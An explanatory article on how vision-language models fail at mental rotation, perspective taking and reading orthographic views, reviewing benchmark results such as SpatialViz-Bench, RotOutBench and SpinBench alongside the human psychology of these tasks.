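# Spatial reasoning failures in vision-language models: mental rotation, view transformation and design work

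## What are mental rotation and view transformation?

Mental rotation is working out how an object would look after a turn, without seeing it turned, as when someone judges whether a sofa will go through a door on its end. View transformation is working out how an object or scene looks from a viewpoint other than the one shown, as when someone tells a visitor which door will be on their left. Vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text as input and answer in text, often fail at both, even when they describe the picture correctly.

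The string "6b" reads "q9" when turned upside down. *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine VLMs on strings like this. Most could read them either way up, but when asked what the upright "6b" would read after a half turn, most answered "b6" or "6b".

Spatial visualization is broader than mental rotation. It covers any imagined change to an object, such as turning, folding or cutting it, that helps someone find what is not shown. In the paper-folding test, the usual example, someone folds a sheet and punches a hole through it, and the solver has to work out where the holes will be when the sheet is unfolded.

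Perspective taking is view transformation in which the new viewpoint belongs to a person or is named in the question. Psychologists divide it into two levels. Level 1 is knowing what someone else can see, and level 2 is knowing how it looks to them. *The use of embodied self-rotation for visual and spatial perspective-taking* (Surtees, Apperly and Samson, 2013) describes the classic demonstration with three-year-olds. Children who saw a cat on their side of a card could report that the adult opposite saw the dog on the other side. They could not report that a picture of a turtle lying flat on the table, the right way up for them, looked upside down to the adult. In Piaget and Inhelder's three mountains task, which *Picturing perspectives* describes, children up to the age of nine or ten often picked their own view of a model landscape when asked what an observer elsewhere would see. Egocentric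 bias is this tendency to answer from one's own viewpoint (or, for a model, the camera's) when the question concerns another.

A frame of reference is the viewpoint that gives words such as "left" and "in front" their meaning. *Do Vision-Language Models Represent Space and How?* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a picture of a ball, a car and a woman. The ball is behind the car from the camera's viewpoint, to the left of the car from the woman's, and to the right of the car from the car's own. All three descriptions are true, but English speakers usually assume the camera's viewpoint when no frame is mentioned. Languages also differ in how they assign a front to an object that has none of its own, such as a ball. English speakers treat the side nearest to them as the front, while Hausa speakers treat the far side as the front, as if the ball faced the same way they do.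 A test question that doesn't specify the frame can therefore have more than one right answer.

### Turning the object and moving the viewer

A viewer who walks a quarter of the way anticlockwise around a statue sees the same side of it as one who stands still while the statue makes a quarter turn clockwise. Suppose the origin is at the centre of the statue and the camera is at position *c*. If the statue makes a rotation *R*, a point *x* on it moves to *Rx*, and its position relative to the camera is *Rx − c*. If the camera instead makes the opposite rotation around the statue, turning to keep facing it, the camera ends up at *R⁻¹c*. In the camera's turned axes, the unmoved point is at *R(x − R⁻¹c)*, which is also *Rx − c*.

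Turning an object produces the same full image as moving the viewer only if everything else in view turns with the object. In a museum, the part of the wall visible behind a statue changes when a visitor walks around the statue, but not when the statue turns. The shadows also differ, because the lamps stay in place relative to the visitor only when the statue turns. An unshaded line drawing of a single object on a blank background looks the same either way, so a test that uses such drawings cannot show which of the two operations a solver used.

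Turning the picture itself, as with "6b", only moves what is already visible. A turn in depth brings hidden faces into view and hides others, so the solver has to know or guess something about the object's shape. *Rotated, but How Far?* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tests only turns in depth. The camera stays fixed while a product on a turntable rotates about its vertical axis. The 72 views are 5° apart, so every question about the angle has an exact answer.

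People seem to carry out the two equivalent operations differently. Loy and Demberg (2023), in *Individual Differences in Spatial Orientation Modulate Perspective Taking in Listeners*, review studies in which response times rose steadily with the angle when people imagined an object turning. When people imagined themselves at another place, the pattern was less regular, performance was usually worst at 180°, and the results depended on which way their own body was facing. Amihai, Kozhevnikov and Kozhevnikov (2026), in *Distinct Neural Dynamics of Spatial Transformations*, recorded the brain activity of 20 people who solved the same map problems both by rotating the map and by imagining themselves standing in it. Larger angles slowed people down in both conditions. Angle affected the brain signal over the right rear of the head when people rotated the map, and over the left centre when they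 imagined standing in it. Earlier brain-imaging studies disagree about how much the two processes share, and a study of 20 people will not settle the question. The behavioural difference is old and well replicated, though, so success at one task is weak evidence of success at the other.

### The experiment of 1971

*Mental Rotation of Three-Dimensional Objects* (Shepard and Metzler, 1971) introduced the idea of mental rotation and the standard way to measure it. Eight adults each judged 1,600 pairs of line drawings. Every drawing showed ten cubes joined face to face into an arm with three right-angled bends. Participants pulled a right-hand lever if the two drawings showed the same shape and a left-hand lever if they did not.

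In half of the pairs the shapes were the same, and their orientations differed by 0° to 180° in steps of 20°. Some were turned in the plane of the paper and others in depth. In the other half, the second shape was a mirror image of the first, usually turned as well. Mirror images were used because they have the same cubes, bends and arm lengths as the original, so people could not rule them out by spotting an odd detail. No rotation can line up the two shapes, just as turning a left glove can't make it a right one. Most later tests, including those for VLMs, use mirror images among their wrong options for the same reason.

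People made mistakes on only 3.2% of trials. For pairs that matched, the average response time rose in a straight line with the angle, from about 1 second at 0° to between 4 and 6 seconds at 180°, depending on the person, which corresponds to a rate of roughly 60° per second. Turns in depth took no longer than turns in the plane of the paper. If people had been comparing the flat drawings line by line, the depth pairs should have been slower, because a turn in depth changes the drawing far more. Participants reported that they had imagined one object turning until it matched the other.

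Many psychologists at the time held that people think entirely in language, and the result seemed to refute them directly. It suggested that people can hold something picture-like in mind and move it through the positions in between. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Rotation* entry sets out the objections that followed. Some researchers argued that people compare the figures part by part and never turn a whole image. In 1976, after tracking participants' eyes, Just and Carpenter proposed that larger angles simply require more glances back and forth between the two drawings. That explanation does not fit a 1973 experiment by Cooper and Shepard, in which participants judged whether a single tilted letter was normal or mirror-reversed. Response times still rose with the tilt, though less neatly, even though there was no second picture to glance at. In other experiments, Cooper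 explicitly told people to rotate an image, so they may have produced the timing they thought the experimenters wanted. The experiments leave little doubt that response time is linked to angle, but researchers still dispute what the mind does to produce that link.

In *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning*, Budny, Ghods and colleagues (2025) tested people and VLMs on a version of the task with pairs of letter-like shapes. People again took longer as the angle grew, and made somewhat more errors. The models' accuracy fell much more steeply, especially beyond 75°. Budny and colleagues favour the explanation that people spend extra time on a harder rotation, while a VLM can work step by step only in words, and a continuous rotation is hard to put into words.

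### How a VLM takes in an image

A VLM first divides the image into a grid of small square patches. For example, a 448 × 448 pixel image divided into 14 × 14 pixel patches gives 32 × 32 = 1,024 patches. A vision encoder, a neural network trained on many images, then turns each patch into a list of numbers called its features. Each patch also carries a code for its row and column, and the encoder mixes information between patches, so the features of a patch showing a chair leg also reflect the rest of the chair.

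The features then pass through a projection layer, which converts them into the form that the language model uses for words. The language model receives the converted features along with the question and writes its answer one word or piece of a word at a time. *Spatial CAPTCHA* (Kharlamova, He and colleagues, 2025) calls this sequence of encoder, projection layer and language model the canonical design, and most of the models in the tests below are variations on it.

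No step in this chain has to build a 3D model of the object. The patches lie in a flat grid, their position codes record where they are in the picture but not how far they are from the camera, and the output is text. Training might still lead a network to form something like a 3D model among its features if that helped it produce the right words, but it can answer many questions without one. For example, it can tell that a cup is to the left of a plate because the cup's patches have lower column numbers. *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (2026) offers evidence that models rely on something like this shortcut. Mirroring only the position codes in open models of the Qwen and InternVL families reversed 84–96% of their left-right answers. The shortcut gives the wrong answer when the question is about left and right as seen by someone sitting on the far side of the table.

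### Orthographic projection

In a photograph, distant things look smaller and nearer things hide what is behind them. Engineers need to show an object's exact sizes and every face, so they draw it several times, each time straight on along one axis. Each drawing is an orthographic projection, in which distance from the viewer has no effect on size. If *x* is width, *y* is depth and *z* is height, the front view keeps *x* and *z* and drops *y*, the top view keeps *x* and *y*, and the side view keeps *y* and *z*.

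A stepped block made of three cubes, two stacked on the left and one on the right, looks like an L from the front. From above it is two squares side by side, and this view doesn't show that one is higher. From the right it is two squares, one above the other. The lower square is the end of the step, and the upper one is part of the taller stack behind it. From the left it is an upright rectangle, drawn with a dashed line halfway up to mark the step hidden behind it.

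No single view determines the shape. The top view would be the same if the left-hand stack were five cubes high, and the front view would be the same if the whole block were ten cubes deep. The front and top views together are enough for this block, if the reader matches the edges in one to the edges in the other. Each view shows what someone would see, without perspective, after moving a quarter turn around or over the block, so reading a drawing is view transformation in steps of 90°.

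### Scoring

Most tests of these abilities are multiple choice, because a program can mark them. Random guessing scores 25% on average with four options and 50% with two, so a score is hard to interpret without this chance level. Cohen's kappa puts tests with different numbers of options on one scale. If every option is right equally often, kappa is the accuracy minus the chance level, divided by one minus the chance level. Guessing then scores 0 and a perfect result scores 1.

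*Mind the Gap* (Stogiannidis, McDonagh and Tsaftaris, March 2025) reports accuracy and chance levels for 1,800 questions. The figures below are for GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, with kappa calculated from the accuracy and chance levels.

| Task | Accuracy | Chance level | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which way an object faces (yes or no) | 72.5% | 50% | 0.45 |
| Spatial relations between objects | 66.5% | 25% | 0.55 |
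| Finding the way in a maze | 32.8% | 25% | 0.10 |
| Paper folding | 36.0% | 33.3% | 0.04 |
| Mental rotation, easier version | 32.5% | 33.3% | −0.01 |
| Mental rotation, harder version | 20.0% | 25% | −0.07 |

GPT-4o has higher accuracy on judging which way an object faces than on spatial relations, but lower kappa. The negative value in the last row is probably noise. Random guessing on 200 four-option questions scores between about 19% and 31% in 95% of cases, and every model that Stogiannidis and colleagues tested on the harder version scored in that range.

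Scores well below chance indicate that a model is consistently using the wrong method, since guessing would do better. *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a level 2 test in which a model must say what a toy monkey sees on the card in front of it. Of the models tested, 91.3% scored below the 25% chance level, and about three quarters of the errors reproduced the camera's view.

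The choice of wrong options affects scores as much as their number does. In *4MT-VLM* (2026), a scene-recognition test, GPT-5.6 Luna got every trial right when the viewpoint stayed the same and 31% right when it changed, with chance at 25%. The model's score on changed viewpoints rose to 55% in otherwise identical trials where the nearest wrong option was a median of 31.4 metres from the right one instead of 6.8 metres.

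Some tests ask for an exact answer instead, such as a string or an angle in degrees. Guesses are then rarely right, and near misses get no credit, so answering "b6" when the correct answer is "q9" scores zero, the same as a blank. In *Rotated, but How Far?*, people always noticed whether an object had turned, and 88.9% of the time they could tell a small turn from a medium or a large one. They named the exact angle only 56.5% of the time, mostly confusing neighbours such as 30° and 45°. A score of 50% is therefore close to human performance on exact angles but far below it on telling small, medium and large turns apart.

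Human baselines also have weaknesses. Kharlamova and colleagues give a human score of 99.8% when they compare their test with others but 89.5% in their main results, and they selected only 70 of their 1,050 questions for people to answer. The discrepancy hardly matters for o4-mini, the best model they tested in 2025, which scored 31.0%, but it would matter a lot for a model scoring 90%.

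## Can models predict how a rotated object will look?

A figure made of four cubes can show what a mental rotation test requires and why mirror images are the hardest wrong answers to rule out. With *x* pointing right, *y* away from the viewer and *z* up, the cubes sit at (0,0,0), (1,0,0), (1,1,0) and (1,1,1), so the chain runs right, then back, then up. A quarter turn about the vertical axis, anticlockwise from above, moves each point (*x*, *y*, *z*) to (−*y*, *x*, *z*). A left-right mirror of the original moves each point to (−*x*, *y*, *z*).

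| | Original | After the quarter turn | Mirror image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube 1 | (0,0,0) | (0,0,0) | (0,0,0) |
| Cube 2 | (1,0,0) | (0,1,0) | (−1,0,0) |
| Cube 3 | (1,1,0) | (−1,1,0) | (−1,1,0) |
| Cube 4 | (1,1,1) | (−1,1,1) | (−1,1,1) |
| Steps | right, back, up | back, left, up | left, back, up |
| Determinant of the steps | +1 | +1 | −1 |

The determinant combines the three steps into one number. For steps (*a*, *b*, *c*), (*d*, *e*, *f*) and (*g*, *h*, *i*), it is *a*(*ei* − *fh*) − *b*(*di* − *fg*) + *c*(*dh* − *eg*). The original steps are (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1), which give 1 × (1 − 0) = 1. After the quarter turn they are (0,1,0), (−1,0,0) and (0,0,1), which give −1 × (−1 − 0) = 1. The mirror image changes only the first step, to (−1,0,0), which gives −1. Rotation never changes the determinant, but mirroring reverses its sign, so no series of rotations can turn the original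 into its mirror image. Starting from the other end of the chain gives the same sign.

As with Shepard and Metzler's figures, counting cubes and bends does not distinguish the turned figure from the mirror image, and neither does the distance from the first cube to the last, which is √3 in both. In the table, the two figures even have three of their four cubes in the same places. A solver needs the direction of all three steps, and getting one wrong, such as placing the last cube below the third instead of above it, reverses the answer. A model that read the coordinates correctly could do the rest by arithmetic, without imagining the figure.

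Stogiannidis and colleagues tried to make the coordinates easier to read. In the easier of their two mental rotation tests they coloured the shapes, drew a 3D grid behind them and removed one of the mirror images from the options. The models still scored between 27% and 36%, around the chance level of 33.3%.

### SpatialViz-Bench

*SpatialViz-Bench* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2025) gave 27 models a much broader test, with 1,180 multiple-choice questions in 12 tasks. A program that drives the CAD software FreeCAD generated the questions for 11 of the tasks, so they were probably not in the models' training data. Experts wrote the questions for the other task, which covers mechanical systems. For comparison, eight graduate students in mechanical engineering and computer science, all with strong spatial skills, answered 72 of the questions without scratch paper or a time limit.

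The two best models were Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o1. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The last column gives the accuracy of a run of random guesses, so it varies from task to task.

| Task | What the solver has to find | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o1 | Guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D rotation | A flat pattern after a turn | 90.00 | 52.50 | 62.50 | 23.75 |
| 3D rotation | A stack of cubes after a turn | 79.16 | 32.50 | 28.75 | 27.50 |
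| Three-view projection | The left view of a solid | 87.50 | 47.00 | 49.00 | 31.00 |
| Paper folding | Holes in the unfolded sheet | 93.75 | 43.33 | 28.33 | 19.17 |
| Cube unfolding | The flat net of a cube | 75.00 | 31.67 | 34.17 | 20.00 |
| Cube reconstruction | The cube that a net makes | 72.92 | 30.00 | 26.67 | 25.83 |
| Cross-section | The shape of a cut through a solid | 72.92 | 33.33 | 37.50 | 30.00 |
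| Cube counting | The number of cubes in a stack | 70.83 | 55.00 | 40.83 | 25.00 |
| Cube assembly | The missing part of a stack | 82.50 | 36.25 | 33.75 | 30.00 |
| Arrow moving | Where moving arrows end up | 90.00 | 95.00 | 67.50 | 28.75 |
| Block moving | Where blocks end up under gravity | 87.50 | 35.00 | 52.50 | 16.25 |
| Mechanical system | How motion passes between parts | 87.50 | 58.75 | 52.50 | 25.00 |
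| All questions | | 82.46 | 44.66 | 41.36 | 25.08 |

A language model that received only the text of the questions scored 25.86%, so the wording doesn't give the answers away.

o1 scored 62.50% on 2D rotation and 28.75% on 3D rotation. In the 2D task the whole pattern is already visible. The 3D questions, as Hayashi and Hirata (2026), in *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models*, describe them, show one stack of cubes and three others, and the solver has to pick the one that no rotation of the first can produce. The wrong stack is a mirror image or lacks a cube. With three options the chance level is 33.3%, so neither o1 nor Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than guessing.

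Both models did better on the three-view task, where the solver picks the left view of an object. The wrong options include a view from another side, a flipped view and the correct view with a line missing. At one difficulty level the objects are real engineering parts. o1 got about half of these questions right, compared with 87.50% for people.

*Spatial-DISE* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2025), a smaller test with a broader human sample, gave a similar result. It tested 32 models on 559 questions in 10 tasks, including rotation in two and three dimensions. The models averaged 28.4%, with chance at 25%, and the best, Doubao-1.5-thinking, reached 42.0%. The 54 human participants, aged 15 to 55, gave 1,679 answers and averaged 76.8%. Tasks with several steps were especially hard. In the fold-and-punch task, a version of the paper-folding test, the models averaged 25.4% and Doubao-1.5-thinking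 got 30.8%.

### Scores of 2026 models

Scores for newer models on SpatialViz-Bench are scarce. The benchmark has no up-to-date leaderboard, and Epoch AI, which tracks AI benchmark results, copies its figures from the paper. Hayashi and Hirata ran GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025, on the 3D rotation task, and it scored 50.0%. Chance is 33.3%, so its kappa is 0.25, compared with 0.69 for people. The task has only 80 questions, so the margin of error on GPT-5.2's score is at least 11 points either way. The model is probably better than guessing and clearly worse than the graduate students.

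*PolyComp* (Patel, July 2026) tested later models on a harder problem that combines rotation with assembly. Each question shows a solid made of cubes from two sides, along with four pairs of loose pieces. Only one pair can form the solid, which a program confirms by trying every possible fit in all 24 orientations that a cube can take. The wrong pairs have the right number of cubes, but one cube is in the wrong place or one piece is a mirror image.

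OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol got 50.0% of these questions right, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got 39.4% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 27.5%, with chance at 25%. GPT-5.6 Sol used about 43,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per question, so its errors are unlikely to come from too little time to reason. The choice of questions lowers these scores, because the earlier GPT-5.5 had got 100 of the 120 problems wrong and the other 20 are the ones it took longest to solve. Patel collected no human scores to compare them with. The differences between types of shape are more informative than the totals. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 81.0% on rectangular blocks split in two and 34.4% on shapes with loops. Patel suggests that a wrong piece is easier to rule out when the finished solid is a plain block, because the piece may stick out past the edge or leave a corner empty.

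### Do models misread the picture or fail to turn it?

A model can get a rotation question wrong by misreading the figure or by reading it correctly and rotating it incorrectly. Wang, Pei and colleagues had two annotators, assisted by Gemini 2.5 Pro, sort the errors of four models into six types. Nearly 60% were errors of perception or spatial transformation. Another 23% or so came from choosing a poor method, as when Gemini 2.5 Pro applied physics formulas to a mechanism instead of tracing the motion through it. The annotators agreed closely, but they were judging the models' written reasoning, which may not reflect how the models reached their answers. Qwen2.5-VL-72B made fewer errors than the 7B version (272 against 328), but the mix of error types was much the same.

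Huang and colleagues reached a different conclusion from their own error analysis. They attribute the failures on Spatial-DISE to weak rule-following and weak mental simulation, and think perception is a minor factor. Some of the disagreement may arise because the studies used different questions, but sorting errors by hand is also a poor way to settle it, because a model that describes a cube in the wrong place could have made the mistake either in perceiving the cube or in reasoning about it.

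Experiments in which a program does part of the work give clearer evidence. Hayashi and Hirata connected GPT-5.2 to a tool that held a 3D model of every object. The model could send commands such as "left:30" and receive a picture of the object after the turn. Across ten runs it scored between 50% and 62.5%, little better than without the tool. It mostly used the new pictures to inspect the objects and describe them in words, and never turned an object until it matched another. When the researchers let it reset every object to a shared standard view, accuracy rose to between 85% and 97.5%, depending on the prompt. The model then only had to spot which picture was different, because matching objects looked identical after a reset. The main obstacle was therefore bringing two objects into the same view, even with a tool that could turn them, rather than comparing pictures.

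*PURESPACE* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on rotation, top-down projection and completing a cube, using stepped blocks that look like small terraced buildings. To improve accuracy, the researchers trained a small network to convert a picture of a block into a list of heights and corner positions. A language model then works out which view the question needs, a graphics program draws the block from that view, and a VLM only has to pick the option closest to the drawing. With this method, GPT-4o's accuracy on rotation questions rose from 37.42% to 98.75% when the wrong options were unrelated blocks, and from 33.92% to 79.83% when they were near copies.

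Li and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is perception. The experiment does not establish that, because the system handled both perception and rotation for the model. The network had also trained on thousands of blocks from the same generator, so the result does not show that the method would work on other objects.

Chain of thought, the written reasoning that helps language models with arithmetic and logic, gave little benefit on these tasks and often lowered scores. In Wang, Pei and colleagues' results for 14 open models on SpatialViz-Bench, 12 models scored lower with chain of thought than without it, one scored the same and one scored higher. The largest drop was in Kimi-VL-A3B-Instruct, from 32.37% to 23.90%. The losses were concentrated in visual tasks such as 3D rotation and three-view projection. Wang, Pei and colleagues think that having to produce an explanation interferes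 with a model's visual judgement. Changing the prompt or the rule for extracting the final answer did not remove the drop.

Their claim that stronger closed models benefit from written reasoning is less well supported. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 26.86% to 32.54%, but GPT-4o barely changed, and Doubao-1.5-vision-pro and Qwen-VL-max each lost about four points. No open model scored above 35% even without written reasoning, so most of their scores could not fall far before reaching chance.

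### Reading a turned picture and predicting one

RotOutBench, which Wang and colleagues presented in *Readable Yet Unpredictable*, tests perception and prediction separately, with three tasks on the same material. The model reads the original picture, reads the picture after a half turn, and predicts from the original alone what text the turned picture would show. The main part has 342 strings of one to five characters made from b, d, p, q, 6 and 9, each of which becomes another character in the set when turned upside down. To predict the result, a model has to replace every character with its upside-down form and reverse the order, so "6b" becomes "q9". The common wrong answer "b6" reverses the order but leaves the characters unchanged. Another wrong answer, "9q", changes the characters correctly but keeps the original order.

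| Model | Reads the original | Reads the turned picture | Predicts the turned picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 99.42% | 99.42% | 0.29% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 98.83% | 99.12% | 2.05% |
| MiniCPM-V-2.6 | 97.95% | 97.66% | 0.58% |
| Qwen3.5-VL-9B | 96.20% | 96.20% | 2.34% |
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | 95.32% | 96.49% | 6.14% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.27% | 94.74% | 2.05% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 89.18% | 89.77% | 2.05% |
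| Gemma3-4B | 23.68% | 23.98% | 0.29% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 13.16% | 12.57% | 1.17% |

A model that repeated the string it sees would score about 2%. The test includes all 36 two-character strings, and six of them, such as "69", read the same after a half turn, so copying would get at least 1.75% of the test right. Only MiniCPM-V-4.5 scored clearly higher.

The test also has 68 pictures whose meaning changes when they are upside down. The models named the content of the turned picture 41% to 59% of the time when they could see it and 9% to 26% of the time when they had to predict it. Wang and colleagues also showed the models four candidate pictures and asked which was the original after a half turn. No model scored above 26.47%, and chance was 25%.

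Other tests by Wang and colleagues make it doubtful that the string failures are visual. Six of the models also received the strings as typed text. Four of them read every string perfectly, but none of the six correctly predicted more than 3.22% of the rotated strings. The models seem either not to know the rule for rotating a string or to be unable to apply it. Explaining in the prompt that the order reverses and each character changes to its rotated form did not help. All the prompts asked for only the final string, which left no room to work through the characters one at a time. The nine models are also small and open, so the near-zero scores are weak evidence of how a large model with room to reason would do.

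Wang and colleagues then examined the internal features of Qwen3.5-VL-9B. At each layer, they compared the features at the point where the answer begins in the prediction task with those in three other conditions. The closest match was a condition in which the model saw the turned picture and the prompt also mentioned a rotation. They then passed each layer's features through the model's final output step to find the leading answer at that layer, which in the late layers was the original string. The model also gave less weight to the image and more to the words of the instruction when predicting than when reading.

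In their interpretation, the model partly forms a representation of the rotated picture, then falls back on the picture it saw. The wrong answers fit this fallback well, but the evidence for a partial rotation is weaker, because the closest condition also shared the prediction task's rotation wording and use of an image. The study did not include a comparison with the original picture under the same wording, which would have shown whether anything about the rotated string was represented.

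### Do errors grow with angle and difficulty?

If VLMs carried out something like a rotation, they might make more errors at the angles where people need more time. The letter test by Budny and colleagues used 26 shapes at 36 angles spaced 10° apart. Half of the 3,744 pairs showed the same shape twice, and half showed a shape and its mirror image. Between 0° and 90°, models were less accurate at the angles where people were slower, with a correlation of −0.88.

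The correlation doesn't show that the models rotated anything. At 10°, two copies of a letter nearly overlap, so comparing the pictures without rotating them will usually separate a match from a mirror image. At 90°, the copies overlap little. A model that never rotates the letters would therefore also do worse as the angle grows, until it was guessing. The scores fit this explanation, since models without chain of thought averaged 47.8% for angles from 90° to 270°, where chance is 50%. People scored 75.2%.

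Other results fit the view of Budny and colleagues that VLMs can work step by step only in words. A model can count shapes in different colours by naming them one at a time, and training in step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy on that task from 91.3% to 99.7%. The same kind of training made almost no difference to rotation. Models without chain of thought scored 56.7% over all angles, and a group of reasoning models (o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4) scored 58.1%. When o3 could use tools to crop and turn the images, it scored 88.8% on the large angles, better than people. Turning the image is enough to solve the task for a flat letter, but it can't reveal the hidden side of a cube stack.

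Human response time is also a less regular measure of difficulty than the straight line from 1971 suggests. *A Deep Learning Model of Mental Rotation Informed by Interactive VR Experiments* (2025) reports that people's response times vary widely at large angles, both in its own experiment and in a public dataset from 2015, and questions whether people rotate objects at a fixed speed. The average over many people can still rise smoothly with angle, as it did for Budny and colleagues, but it is a poor guide to how hard any single question is.

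On other tests, models also make more errors on harder questions, though less consistently. *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems* (Mason, Gjølbye and colleagues, 2025) reports that vision encoders on their own do worse as rotations become more complex and hide more of the object. In SpatialViz-Bench, the harder 3D rotation questions have larger stacks of cubes, and only Gemini 2.5 Pro and o1 did significantly worse on them. Wang, Pei and colleagues explain that the other models were already guessing on the easier questions, so their scores could not fall further. That is probably right, but the drop in the two best models is thin evidence that larger stacks cause more errors, since their overall scores on the task were no better than chance.

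Li and colleagues, by contrast, report no clear relation between accuracy and difficulty in PureSpace. People scored 97.08% on its easy questions and 94.17% on its hard ones, while GPT-4o scored 36.28% and 44.50%. Several other models also did better on the hard set.

PureSpace varies difficulty differently from the letter test. The object always turns by 45°, and the questions differ in how similar the wrong options are to the right one. In an easy question the wrong options are unrelated blocks, and in a hard question each is a copy of the correct block with one corner moved. More distinct wrong options raised a model's score in *4MT-VLM*, so one would expect the easy questions to be easier for models here too.

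The overall averages also combine three tasks that behave differently:

| Model | Rotation, easy | Rotation, hard | Projection, easy | Projection, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.42% | 33.92% | 35.67% | 57.25% |
| GPT-5 | 40.25% | 31.00% | 39.25% | 43.58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.08% | 29.92% | 33.08% | 49.92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.75% | 26.00% | 35.58% | 44.08% |

All four closed models did worse on the hard questions for rotation, as people did, but better on them for projection. A flaw in the hard questions could explain the reversal. Each wrong option differs from the correct block by one moved corner, so two wrong options usually differ from each other by two. The correct option is therefore the one most like the rest, and a model could favour it without using the question picture. This would work well for projection, where every option is a flat view from above, but less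 well for rotation, where the options can show the block from different sides. Li and colleagues did not test whether models can find the answer from the options alone, which could be done by removing the question picture from the hard questions.

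## Can models work out a scene from another viewpoint?

A cup and a bowl stand on a table. From the camera, the cup is on the left and nearer, and the bowl is on the right and farther away. Suppose *x* points right, *y* points away from the camera, *z* points up and the origin is the middle of the table. The cup could then be at (−1, −1, 0) and the bowl at (1, 1, 0).

How the table looks to any other viewer depends on the direction the viewer faces, *f*, and the up direction, *u*, which is (0, 0, 1) for anyone standing upright. The cross product *f* × *u* gives the direction to the viewer's right, *r*. If *f* is (*a*, *b*, 0), then *r* is (*b*, −*a*, 0). The dot product of an object's coordinates with *r* gives how far to the right it appears, and the dot product with *f* gives how far away it is.

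Someone behind the table looks back towards the camera, so *f* is (0, −1, 0) and *r* is (−1, 0, 0). For the cup, both sums are 1, so the cup appears on the right and farther away. For the bowl, both are −1, so it appears on the left and nearer. Someone at the left end of the table looks along (1, 0, 0), so *r* is (0, −1, 0) and the rightward sum is −*y*. The object nearer the original camera has the smaller *y*, so it appears on the right, whichever side of the picture it was on.

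| Viewer stands | *f* | *r* | Cup | Bowl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the camera | (0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | left, near | right, far |
| Behind the table | (0, −1, 0) | (−1, 0, 0) | right, far | left, near |
| At the left end | (1, 0, 0) | (0, −1, 0) | right, near | left, far |
| At the right end | (−1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | left, far | right, near |

For the view from behind, a solver can swap left with right and near with far without doing any geometry. This swap fails for the views from the ends, where left and right depend on what was near and far in the picture. Reading one view of an engineering drawing from another takes the same kind of exchange between axes. From the corner between the camera and the left end, *f* points along (1, 1, 0), and the cup stands directly in front of the bowl. To work that out, the solver needs the objects' positions as well as words.

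### Views from behind and from the side

Telling left from right in a single picture is no longer hard for the best models. *Lost in Space?* (2026) reports near-perfect scores for GPT-5 and the larger Qwen models on a test of how objects are arranged within one image. *SpinBench* (Zhang, Corcodel and colleagues, 2026) tests how models handle changes in viewpoint. Its 2,739 questions cover 51 subtasks in seven groups: recognising an object from several sides, relations within one picture, sideways and forward movement, direction of rotation, choosing a named view of an object, mental rotation, and perspective taking. All the viewpoints lie on a horizontal circle around the scene, so no question involves looking from above or below.

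People scored 91.2%. GPT-5 scored highest of the 43 models at 78.5%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro at 75.2% and InternVL3-38B, the best open model, at 72.6%. Many of the questions have only two options, and the weakest model still scored 45.2%, so kappa, which corrects for chance, is a better measure of what the models can do.

In the perspective-taking group, a model sees a table with several objects from the front and answers a question about how two of them would appear from behind or from one side. Half of the variants also state the relation between the two objects in words, so the model can answer without using the picture. For example, a prompt may say that a meat can is closer and a pudding box farther away, then ask which appears on the left from the left side (the pudding box). The results table gives kappa for people and for six of the models.

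| | Behind, relation stated | Behind, picture only | Side, relation stated | Side, picture only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| o4-mini | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| InternVL3-38B | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 0.35 | −0.12 | −0.06 |

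Zhang and colleagues stress that models differ widely when the prompt states the relation. Seven models scored above 95%, which they take as a sign that models can learn this reasoning, while 16 of the 39 models in the comparison scored below chance. Four small models scored under 10%, which with two options means they almost always repeated the stated relation unchanged. But these scores are for the view from behind, where swapping words is enough to answer correctly. From the side, no model had a kappa above 0.53 even with the relation stated, and Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o fell from perfect scores to near chance. Misreading the picture cannot explain this, because the prompt contained everything the models needed.

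Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o also did much worse on the view from behind when they had to work out the spatial relation themselves, so perception is a separate difficulty. Most models scored lower when Zhang and colleagues placed a depth map beside the picture, and using nearly ten times as many pixels did not systematically improve scores. Choosing which of three photographs shows the scene from a given side was even harder. GPT-5 had a kappa of 0.22 on this task, compared with 0.86 for people.

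Zhang and colleagues also asked many questions in equivalent forms, such as which object is on the left and which is on the right. A pair of answers counts as consistent if the model gets both right or both wrong. GPT-5 was consistent 97.1% of the time, while SpaceThinker-3B, a small model specialised in spatial reasoning, was consistent 11.1% of the time. Random guessing between two options would give about 50%, which suggests that SpaceThinker-3B often gave the same answer whether the question used "left" or "right". Models with higher consistency were also more accurate, with a correlation of 0.89, but a model can be consistent by being wrong both times.

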